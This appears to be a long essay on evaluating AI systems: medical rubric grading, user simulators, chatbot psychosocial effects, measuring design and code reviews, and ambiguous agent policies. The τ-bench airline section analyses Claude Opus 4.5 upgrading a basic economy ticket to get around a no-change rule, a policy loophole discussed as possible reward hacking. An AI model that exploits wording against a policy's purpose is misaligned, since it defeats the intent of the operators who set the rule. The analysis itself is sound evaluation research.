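HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that both rates range from 55% to 75%. The grader's macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to its performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, is 0.709. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and doesn't directly test the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

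Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in this data. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing unusually strict or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. The criterion explains 15.8%, and the individual case accounts for the remaining 81.8%. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding missing details to the conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, but missing context and ambiguous wording together explain only about 3% of its variation.

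### Errors that no criterion anticipates

In the hemophilia example, the last criterion gives points for a specific dose without stating the correct dose. A grader who applied it literally could award all eight points for a dangerous dose.

Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this weakness systematically in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model, used another model to insert one clinical error into each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

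The most common result was a tie. In one of the paper's examples, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scores practically the same as the safe original. To summarize the results, Farrow and colleagues used the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the ties. HealthBench reached 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. If $w$ is the share of pairs the original won and $l$ the share it lost, then

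$$w-l=2(0.599)-1=0.198$$

The original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the damaged version. On HealthBench Professional, a successor based on clinicians' conversations with AI, the result was close to chance. That benchmark averages 2.16 criteria per conversation, compared with 11.45 for the HealthBench sample.

Physicians can often foresee that an answer might fail to send an urgent patient to the hospital, but they can't list every wrong number a model might produce, and dose errors were among the hardest for the rubrics to detect. Farrow and colleagues therefore tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this method extracted the planted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and flagged 87.5% of those claims, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers,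 and nobody verified whether those flags were correct. For now, the method seems more useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read than for producing a score.

The structure of a rubric can also change the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines this in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations. Some of the benchmark's criteria give points for "at least one of the following". If such a criterion is worth 10 points and lists four options, an answer with one of them gets all 10. If each option is instead a separate criterion with an equal share of the points, the same answer gets 2.5. On the affected conversations, splitting these criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, while splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised them by 18.9.

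Splitting a bundled criterion isn't necessarily an improvement, because the physician may have meant that any one option was enough. The six tested models kept the same ranking, so the rubric still worked for comparing them. On MentalHealthBench, which covers 1,215 mental health conversations in eleven languages, splitting mostly raised scores because many of the bundled criteria were penalties. Dixit and Hosseini's results are a good reason not to read a score of 70% as "70% of what a good answer needs".

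### Can a simulated user replace a person?

HealthBench grades a single answer to a prewritten conversation. Testing how an agent handles a conversation as it develops usually requires a user simulator.

The largest comparison here is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

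Simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to provide names, order numbers and dates all at once, so the agent had fewer questions to ask. They also complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulators resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. In a small test, instructions to behave more like a real customer improved some features but lowered GPT-5 mini's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

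The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's final-state check. They considered 70.6% of the runs it failed to be successful, and 33% of the runs it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still have been right in some of those cases, because a customer can't see the database and may not know the policy. The check and the participants' judgments measure different things, and a simulator's evaluation is a poor substitute for either.

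Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulator could raise a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also tested 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks were spread evenly across six difficulty levels, from 0% to 100% success with a simulator, so the agent's average success rate in simulation was 50%. With US participants, it was 45.2%.

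That gap is only about five points because larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The average absolute gap was 15.1 points. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers estimated each task's difficulty from only five runs, and a task with no successes in five runs might have some in the next five.

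The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Chance in those five runs can't easily explain this difference, since the simulated results were the same for both groups. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%, versus 50.6%), which a test with simulators alone would have missed.

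In both studies, participants received a goal before they started. A simulator for open-ended conversation would also have to generate what the person wants and how their mind changes, which seems harder to get right. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended social interactions. Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent cheaply, if people repeat a sample of the conversations.

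### Effects that take weeks to appear

Some effects on users may not appear in any single conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Cheng and colleagues had more participants, but questioned them right after one session.

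The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's own choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

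The table gives regression coefficients for three of these outcomes at the end of the trial, adjusted for participants' initial scores. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and the other two from 1 to 5, so the differences between conditions are small.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
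| Personal instead of free topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

People who used the chatbot more each day also socialized less. The advantages of voice faded with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

The last row is a correlation, because participants decided how long to chat. Someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons might have used the chatbot more. The comparisons between voice and text are stronger evidence, but they aren't purely experimental, because they adjust for daily time spent chatting, which the voice modes increased. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. Without a group that used no chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

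The trial also suggests that scores for individual messages can mislead. Automatic classifiers labelled 47.4% of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 42.7% for the engaging voice and 28.5% for the neutral one. A rubric that rewarded empathy would have ranked text first. But at the same amount of daily use, text users ended up more dependent on the chatbot than users of either voice.

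Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the results may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would need to assign the amount of use at random and include a group without a chatbot.

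## How can a design review be evaluated when there is no complete list of right findings?

In a design review, someone reads a piece of work and says what is wrong with it and which problems matter most. The work may be a construction drawing, a project plan, the interface of an app, a scientific paper or a change to a program. An automaton with a few states can check that the reviewer reads the work, comments on it, and then approves it or asks for changes, but it would accept a review whose only comment is "Looks good to me."

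The value of a design review lies in its comments. To score them, an evaluator has to know which are right and which defects the reviewer missed, but for most designs nobody has a complete list of defects. For wicked problems, people may not even agree on what counts as a defect. Many evaluations use another reviewer's comments as the answer key, which can be badly misleading.

### Two reviewers and one plan

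Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects in a plan, reviewer B finds 10, and six are on both lists. If the evaluator uses A's list as the answer key, B's precision (the share of B's findings that match the key) is 6/10, or 60%, and B's recall (the share of the key that B found) is 6/12, or 50%. B's other four findings count as false alarms, although all four may be real defects that A missed.

The overlap also says something about the defects that both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by capture–recapture: they catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. In the review, B found half of the defects that A had "marked". If B also found half of all the others, B's ten findings are half of the total, which is therefore 20. In general, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ findings and $m$ in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

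$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

The two lists together contain 16 different defects, so about four remain that neither reviewer saw. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives $\frac{13\times 11}{7}-1\approx 19.4$.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers read the same version, worked independently, and were each as likely to find one defect as another. The last assumption nearly always fails, because some defects are easier to spot than others. Both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two language models with similar training may also produce a low estimate if they miss the same defects. Specialists can cause the opposite error. If A checks the budget and B the schedule, few findings overlap and the estimate is too high. The formula also counts every comment as a real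 defect. If two of the comments that only B made are wrong, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 16.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether a document needs a second inspection. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found only 57% of the defects in code and design documents on average. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several estimators on requirements documents that had known defects and had been inspected by software professionals at NASA. The estimates tended to be too low, and no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others.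 *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reports that most evaluations favored the same model, but that the field still needed practical experience with it. With only two reviewers, the estimate is probably best read as a rough minimum, provided that someone has checked that the findings are real.

### Matching against human comments

Code review is the easiest kind of design review to study, because open-source projects publish their reviews. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and other people comment on it before the project merges it. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used engineers' comments on 350 pull requests as the answer key. Eight models found 15% to 31% of the issues in those comments when given only the changed lines and a summary, and all eight did worse with more context.

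These figures measure how often a model raises the same points as the people who happened to review the change. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), 1,189 of ChatGPT's 1,290 comments matched no human comment. Counting all of those as false alarms would give ChatGPT a precision of about 8%. Two of the researchers instead inspected a sample of 292 of them to see whether each described a real problem the human reviewers had missed.

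The overlap can be even smaller when the document is prose. Instruction files tell a coding agent how to behave in a software project, such as which commands to run, so reviewing one resembles reviewing a plan or a policy. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 concerns from reviews of such files. Two people checked each concern by looking at whether the author later changed the text, how the author replied, and whether the claim was true. Three coding agents, running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. They missed many complaints that a rule was unnecessary, outdated or factually wrong.

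Because people had checked the concerns, these misses are better evidence of a weakness than a mismatch with raw comments would be. But the recovery rate doesn't show whether the agents' other comments were useful. The agents reviewed whole pull requests, and 69% of the pull requests in the wider sample changed other files too, so the agents may have commented mostly on code.

### Asking experts about the unmatched comments

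An evaluator can have experts judge comments that aren't in the answer key. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 findings from the original reviews of 200 pull requests. Six models reviewed the same pull requests, and 80 software engineers judged 2,145 of the models' comments, with at least two engineers on each. This added 1,114 valid findings, for a total of 1,505. A reviewer who reported exactly those 1,505 findings would have had a precision of only 26% against the original list.

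The longer list is still incomplete, because it contains only defects that a human reviewer or one of the six models raised. The engineers accepted about half of the models' comments while building the list. But when five of the same models reviewed the pull requests again for the benchmark, their precision was below 16% in 19 of 20 test settings. In the twentieth, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an agent and had 39.9% precision and 10.1% recall. Different prompts and strict matching may explain part of the drop in precision, but the new runs probably also produced valid comments that the list lacks. In a simpler setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 8.7% precision and 42.9% recall, so its ranking depends on whether an evaluator cares about precision or recall.

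Judge models can do this sorting more cheaply. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Judge models checked whether any review comment identified the bug and whether the other comments were constructive. Google's Gemini Code Assist wrote useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third. A team that measured only usefulness might therefore choose a tool that misses most bugs.

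The three judge models in this test agreed on which systems were better, but not on the absolute scores. Three expert developers who independently labelled 60 reviews also disagreed, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Judge models that agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other can replace a single expert, but they can't settle cases on which the experts are divided.

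### How far do expert reviewers agree?

In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, ran a larger test of expert agreement by having two independent committees review the same papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0% of them. The rate falls to 16.0% if some borderline acceptances and rejections count as agreement.

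This sounds fairly consistent, but most of the agreement is about rejections. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees deciding at random would disagree on

$$2\times 0.227\times 0.773\approx 35\%$$

of papers. If both committees accept equally many papers, a disagreement rate of 23.0% means that each committee accepts 11.5% of all papers against the other's judgment. That is about half of the papers it accepts ($0.115/0.227\approx 0.51$). The conference ran a similar experiment in 2014, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that those committees also agreed on only around 50% of the papers they accepted.

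An AI reviewer as good as the second committee would therefore look mediocre if an evaluator used the first committee's acceptances as the answer key. However, the experiments compare decisions rather than comments. Two committees may notice the same flaws but weigh them differently, so their findings could overlap more or less than their decisions do.

### Planting defects

Evaluators can avoid some of this disagreement by planting defects themselves. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software to Mills, who proposed in 1972 to plant defects in a program and use them to estimate the total, as marked animals are used to estimate a population. Suppose an evaluator plants 10 defects in a plan, and a reviewer finds eight of them along with 20 original defects. If planted and original defects are equally easy to find, the reviewer has found about 80% of the originals, so there are about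 25 originals. Critics objected that planted defects are usually much easier to find, which would make this estimate too low.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into this problem with current models. His first set of errors in psychology papers was so obvious that the models quickly found them. He then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting necessary information instead of inserting mistakes. The final test had 100 errors in ten papers:

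| System | Errors found | Comments written | Comments per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Together, the systems found 93 errors, so using different reviewers helped much more than choosing the best one. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and reporting all measures from one paper, and no system reported that they were missing. Capture–recapture could not have revealed such errors either, because it estimates only the number of defects that the reviewers had some chance of finding.

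The other comments could be correct criticisms of the original papers or false alarms, and Litvak did not measure which. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) partly controls for this. Each paper has one clean copy and three damaged copies, and each damaged copy contains the same four types of error. Each type is subtle in one damaged copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. The clean copies are used to measure false positives, but an unaltered paper may contain real mistakes, so someone still has to read the comments on it.

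False alarms can be the main problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of reviewers for digital circuit designs, found that models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Testing with synthetic defects hid some of the models' misses, so the paper recommends using real defects where possible. Asking the model to give its reasoning before its verdict produced the biggest improvement.

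Even with planted errors, an evaluator can misjudge whether a comment has found one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses a points system to match comments to 150 planted errors. A comment needs two points to count as a match. It gets three for naming the right line, up to four for using words from the description of the error, and one for naming the right type of error. A comment on the right line therefore counts even if it describes a different problem. An accurate comment that gives no line number might fail because it uses different words from the description. A judge model could compare the meanings instead, but the evaluator would then have to check the judge's decisions.

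### Watching what authors do

A designer often knows better than an outside expert which comments are worth acting on. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a comment as useful if the developer addresses it before merging the pull request. It gathers new reviews from GitHub every day, and a judge model has matched comments to later changes in about 500,000 pull requests.

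Part of the motivation was that expert lists had proved incomplete. In 50 pull requests where experts had labelled 136 issues, the researchers found 41 further concerns, each raised by at least three independent families of tools. Many of those they inspected were real bugs. At least three of the experts' issues were wrong or debatable.

In the spring of 2026, Cubic had the highest precision of the tools, with developers addressing 75.5% of its comments. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, having raised 49.9% of the issues that developers fixed after the review. All the tools did much worse on large changes. Average recall fell from 59.9% for changes of up to 50 lines to 26.0% for changes of 1,000 lines or more.

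Developers' actions are a noisy signal. More than half of the merged pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, so the main analysis excludes them. A comment also counts as wrong if the developer agrees with it but postpones the fix to another pull request. Experts who independently checked 150 comments judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Tools that did well in this check also tended to have higher precision on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools. However, rankings by F1 score on GitHub were almost uncorrelated with those on the expert-labelled pull requests (−0.05). The method is therefore better suited to judging whether a tool's comments are worth reading than to identifying the best tool overall.

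Another weakness of recall is that a comment can cause the fix that later counts in its favor. If a tool persuades developers to rename a few variables, both its precision and its recall rise, even if it missed a serious bug that the developers never noticed. The work also has possible conflicts of interest, since Martian, the company behind the benchmark, funded it, and two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

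Teams also choose their own tools, so a tool's high score may partly reflect the kind of team that uses it. The researchers adjusted for nine differences, such as the size of the change, and the ranking of tools stayed similar. Random assignment addresses this problem more directly. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in which a language model gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. Reviewers could revise their text or ignore the advice. Because the selection was random, a difference between the reviews that got feedback and those that did not can be attributed to the feedback, although a revised review is not necessarily more accurate.

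### Waiting for failures

Some defects are found only after a project has accepted the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used such defects for half of CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with one known bug. After someone had reported and fixed a bug, the researchers traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that had introduced them. In the other half, human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge. In a check of 40 bugs, 37 were real and detectable from the available information.

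The reviewing agents didn't know there was a bug to find. They listed their comments in order of severity, and three judge models voted on whether any of the first five described the known bug. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private code collections, where more bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

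These results also provide a test of capture–recapture, because the later reports reveal some of what the human reviewers missed. The percentages for Claude Opus 5 translate into these numbers of bugs:

| | Claude found it | Claude missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers found it | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 |

An evaluator who knew only which bugs people and Claude had found would estimate the number that both missed as $102\times 321/398\approx 82$. The true number is at least 179, more than twice the estimate. The estimate is too low because the bugs that people had noticed were also easier for Claude, which found 79.6% of them but only 64.2% of the others. Bugs that nobody has reported yet would make the error larger.

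Later failures are hard to dispute, but they take time to appear and reveal only some defects. A confusing program can work for years while wasting hours of its maintainers' time every week. Consistent with this, human reviewers in CRBugBench were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because it records only whether the agent found the known bug.

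Interfaces rarely fail in a way that produces a bug report, but companies can show two versions to different users and see which one works better. *PerceptUI* (2026) uses a collection of such tests, called WiserUI-Bench, in which experts have written down why the winning version was better. The test results don't depend on the experts' opinions, but they only show which design won. The experts' explanations of why it won, such as the color of a button or the wording of a heading, are still opinions. For individual comments, the paper uses UICrit, a set of critiques that designers wrote about mobile screens, which has the same problem as any other list of human comments.

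### Which findings matter most?

The four remedies differ in how well they handle false alarms and severity:

| Remedy | False alarms | Severity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting defects | Unknown unless someone reads the other comments | The evaluator can set it in advance | Natural defects may be harder to find |
| Expert judgment of unmatched comments | Measured, as far as experts agree | Experts can rate it | Defects that no reviewer raised |
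| Authors' responses | Mixed up with good advice that authors ignored | A trivial fix counts as much as a vital one | Defects that the author also missed |
| Later failures | Not measured | Bug reports give some evidence | Flaws that never cause a reported failure |

Counting findings is a poor way to measure severity. If one reviewer of a building plan reports only that a wall can't carry the floor above it, and another reports eleven mislabelled rooms, the second reviewer gets a much higher count, even though only the first found a problem that could make the building collapse.

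CRBugBench partly measures how well agents prioritize by giving them more credit for putting the known bug near the top. Claude Opus 5 listed it first in 48.3% of the cases where human reviewers had caught the bug, and in 36.2% of the cases where they had not. A lower position isn't always a mistake, because the agent may have found something worse that nobody had recorded. An evaluator can check this only by asking experts to judge the comments listed above the known bug, or to compare whole reviews without knowing who wrote them.

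## What happens when the policy an agent must follow is ambiguous?

A written policy is a useful starting point for a process model because it records what the company allows its staff to do. The evaluator must still translate its sentences into permitted transitions, and one sentence can support two different sets of them. An agent can then fail a test by following the set that the evaluator did not have in mind. The airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench is a well-documented case, and the airline's policy is short enough to identify exactly where the readings differ.

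### One policy and one correct database

The τ-bench family of tests comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In the original version, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, an agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a company's database. The user simulator follows an instruction that the agent can't see. After the conversation, a program computes the reward

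$$r = r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever option saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if it mentions the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

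This kind of grading needs tasks with exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for each customer, ran an agent on it, read the log and revised the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. For the retail tasks, they also ran an agent more than 40 times per task and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. This method works well for finding instructions that leave out a detail, such as which card to use. It works less well for finding a second reading of the policy, because that reading won't affect the results until an agent is capable enough to notice it and act on it.

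*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) revised the retail and airline tasks and added a telecom domain, in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The telecom tasks leave little to interpret because a program checks whether the customer's phone works at the end. In the airline domain, the right outcome often depends on what the policy means.

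Yao and colleagues acknowledged that this grading can reward corrupt successes, such as a return the customer never confirmed. The airline case is the opposite problem, because the agent arguably followed every rule but scored zero.

### The upgrade

The simulated airline sells basic economy, economy and business tickets. Its policy forbids modifying basic economy flights and allows changes to other reservations. It also lets every customer, including those in basic economy, change cabin while keeping the same flights. The customer pays the difference if the new cabin costs more and gets a refund if it costs less. The booking software doesn't enforce the rule on flight changes, so the agent has to apply it.

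In one test case, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flights. In reasoning that Anthropic published, the model notes that the policy clearly rules out a direct change, then finds the clause about cabins and concludes that upgrading first would cost more but stay within the policy.

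Whether that is right depends on when a ticket has to be basic economy for the rule to apply. If only the cabin at the moment of the change matters, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{change} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{basic})$$

If the rule applies to any ticket that the customer bought as basic economy, it is

$$\text{bought\_basic} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{change}$$

A small DFA can enforce either formula. The airline might also have meant something broader, that no basic economy customer should end up on a different flight by any route. The three readings give different verdicts on the same logs:

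| What the agent does | Cabin at the time of the change | Cabin at purchase | No different flight by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Changes the flight directly | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Upgrades, then changes the flight | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cancels within 24 hours of booking, then books another flight | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The last row matters because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists cancelling and rebooking as another loophole that the model used. Yet the policy explicitly allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, and Yao and colleagues presented cancelling and rebooking as correct in the example that opens their paper. The agent in that example refuses to change a basic economy ticket but offers to cancel it and book a new one, because the customer bought it less than a day earlier. A grader who applied the broadest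 reading would mark that agent's response as a failure.

Considering the rule's purpose only partly resolves the ambiguity. Airlines probably restrict cheap tickets so that people who want flexibility pay for it. Suppose a customer paid $100 for basic economy, and the same flight costs $180 in economy. They pay $80 to upgrade and another $20 to move to a later flight that costs $200 in economy. The airline has received the full economy price, so the upgrade arguably respects the rule's purpose. The system card mentions that the model could also downgrade the ticket afterwards. If basic economy on the later flight costs $110, the customer gets $90 back, has paid $110 in total, and holds the changed basic economy ticket that the rule was supposed to prevent.

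Reading every clause literally can also produce results no airline would want. The policy allows customers to cancel any business flight, so a basic economy customer could upgrade to business, cancel, and apparently get a full refund. If an evaluator accepts upgrading before a flight change because the policy permits each step, they need a different reason to reject upgrading before a cancellation.

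### Two judgments from one company

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution and blames the failing score on the benchmark's designers not having anticipated it. It adds that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. (Reward hacking means satisfying the wording of a rule or the formula for a score in a way its author didn't intend.)

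The system card describes the upgrade less favorably, as a policy-compliant path "to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and as a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also reports that empathy seemed to drive the behavior. When a simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Nobody had instructed the model to look for loopholes, and the behavior appeared in several versions saved during training.

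The two accounts agree on what the model did but differ on how much weight to give the airline's unstated purpose, so more evidence about the run wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, sides with the announcement as long as the agent has no explicit instruction to follow the spirit of the rules. He would expect a human representative to do the same, writes that some have done it for him, and thinks an airline that objects should fix its rule. That seems a fair standard for judging the agent's conduct. The system card's concern is still relevant to a company deciding whether to use the model, since few companies have written down every outcome they want to prevent.

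### What the corrected scores measure

Anthropic made its own version of the airline tasks, which corrected several faults in the task setup and grading, including the handling of loopholes. It submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors and published both sets of scores:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
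| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The domain has 50 tasks, so each is worth two points and the gain for Opus 4.5 corresponds to about nine tasks. Repairs unrelated to the loopholes probably account for a large part of this gain, because the older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much and the system card attributes the loophole behavior only to Opus 4.5. The corrections also change how the models compare. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones, and Sonnet 4.5 loses its seven-point lead over Opus 4.1.

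Anthropic, whose models benefited from these corrections, made them itself. It also added instructions addressing Claude's known weaknesses to the agent's prompt, and used Claude Opus 4.1 to play the customer. Anthropic itself advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how reliably they follow policies.

A cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline tasks, described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the 50, which is independent evidence that the tasks needed repair. The other 24 had problems such as values of the wrong data type in the answer key, vague descriptions, and requests for flights on past dates. Some answer keys contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. So even the people who prepared the benchmark didn't always apply its policy correctly. Barres and colleagues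 may have fixed some of these faults when they revised the tasks for τ²-bench.

The current version is τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 18, 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it includes fixes from an Amazon audit and from other outside contributors, several of them from Anthropic. These fixes correct errors in the answer keys, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading, so airline scores from 2025 aren't directly comparable with new ones. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged copy of the benchmark, has 375 tasks in four domains.

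The new domain is a bank with 698 internal documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the domain's tasks, and only 40% of tasks succeeded even when the agent was given exactly the documents it needed. Much of the difficulty is therefore in applying the rules correctly, not just finding them. But the database check can't distinguish an agent that misread a clear document from one that chose a defensible reading of an unclear one.

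### Why rules run out

Legal philosophers described this problem long before language models had policies to follow. H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a motorized toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used the term "open texture" for the way general words leave some cases undecided.

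Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove open texture completely. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly undecided until a new case forces a choice. Someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered whether a little noise is worth a child's enjoyment of a toy car. An official who later rules on the toy car settles a question that the rule left open. An evaluator who writes the answer key for a doubtful case does the same, often without realizing it.

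Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that even clear words can leave a rule's application in doubt. He imagined people wanting to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a ban meant to protect walkers from traffic may have no reason to cover it. The airline case resembles Fuller's truck more than Hart's roller skates, because nobody doubts that an upgraded ticket is an economy ticket. The disagreement is over whether the rule's purpose should override its wording.

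Evaluators should look for these two problems in different ways. Open texture often becomes apparent when someone writes the labelling function and has to decide whether a scratch counts as damage. A conflict between a policy's words and its purpose can go unnoticed at that stage. In the airline case, the software labels every step correctly, and the problem is the order in which the agent combines the steps.

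### Writing a law as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London translated a large part of a real statute into rules that a computer could apply. Under the act's first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled in the country at the time. In simplified form, with all conditions on the parent applying at the time of birth:

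$$\text{citizen}(x) \leftarrow \text{born\_in\_UK}(x)\wedge \text{after\_start}(x)\wedge \text{parent}(y,x)\wedge\big(\text{citizen}(y)\vee\text{settled}(y)\big)$$

Given the facts about a family, the program can derive whether a child is a citizen and list the rules it used.

Some provisions needed more than this. For example, if someone finds an abandoned newborn in the country, the act presumes the child qualifies unless there is evidence to the contrary. The program then has to draw a conclusion from a lack of contrary evidence, and might have to withdraw it later. Logic programming has ways of handling this technical problem.

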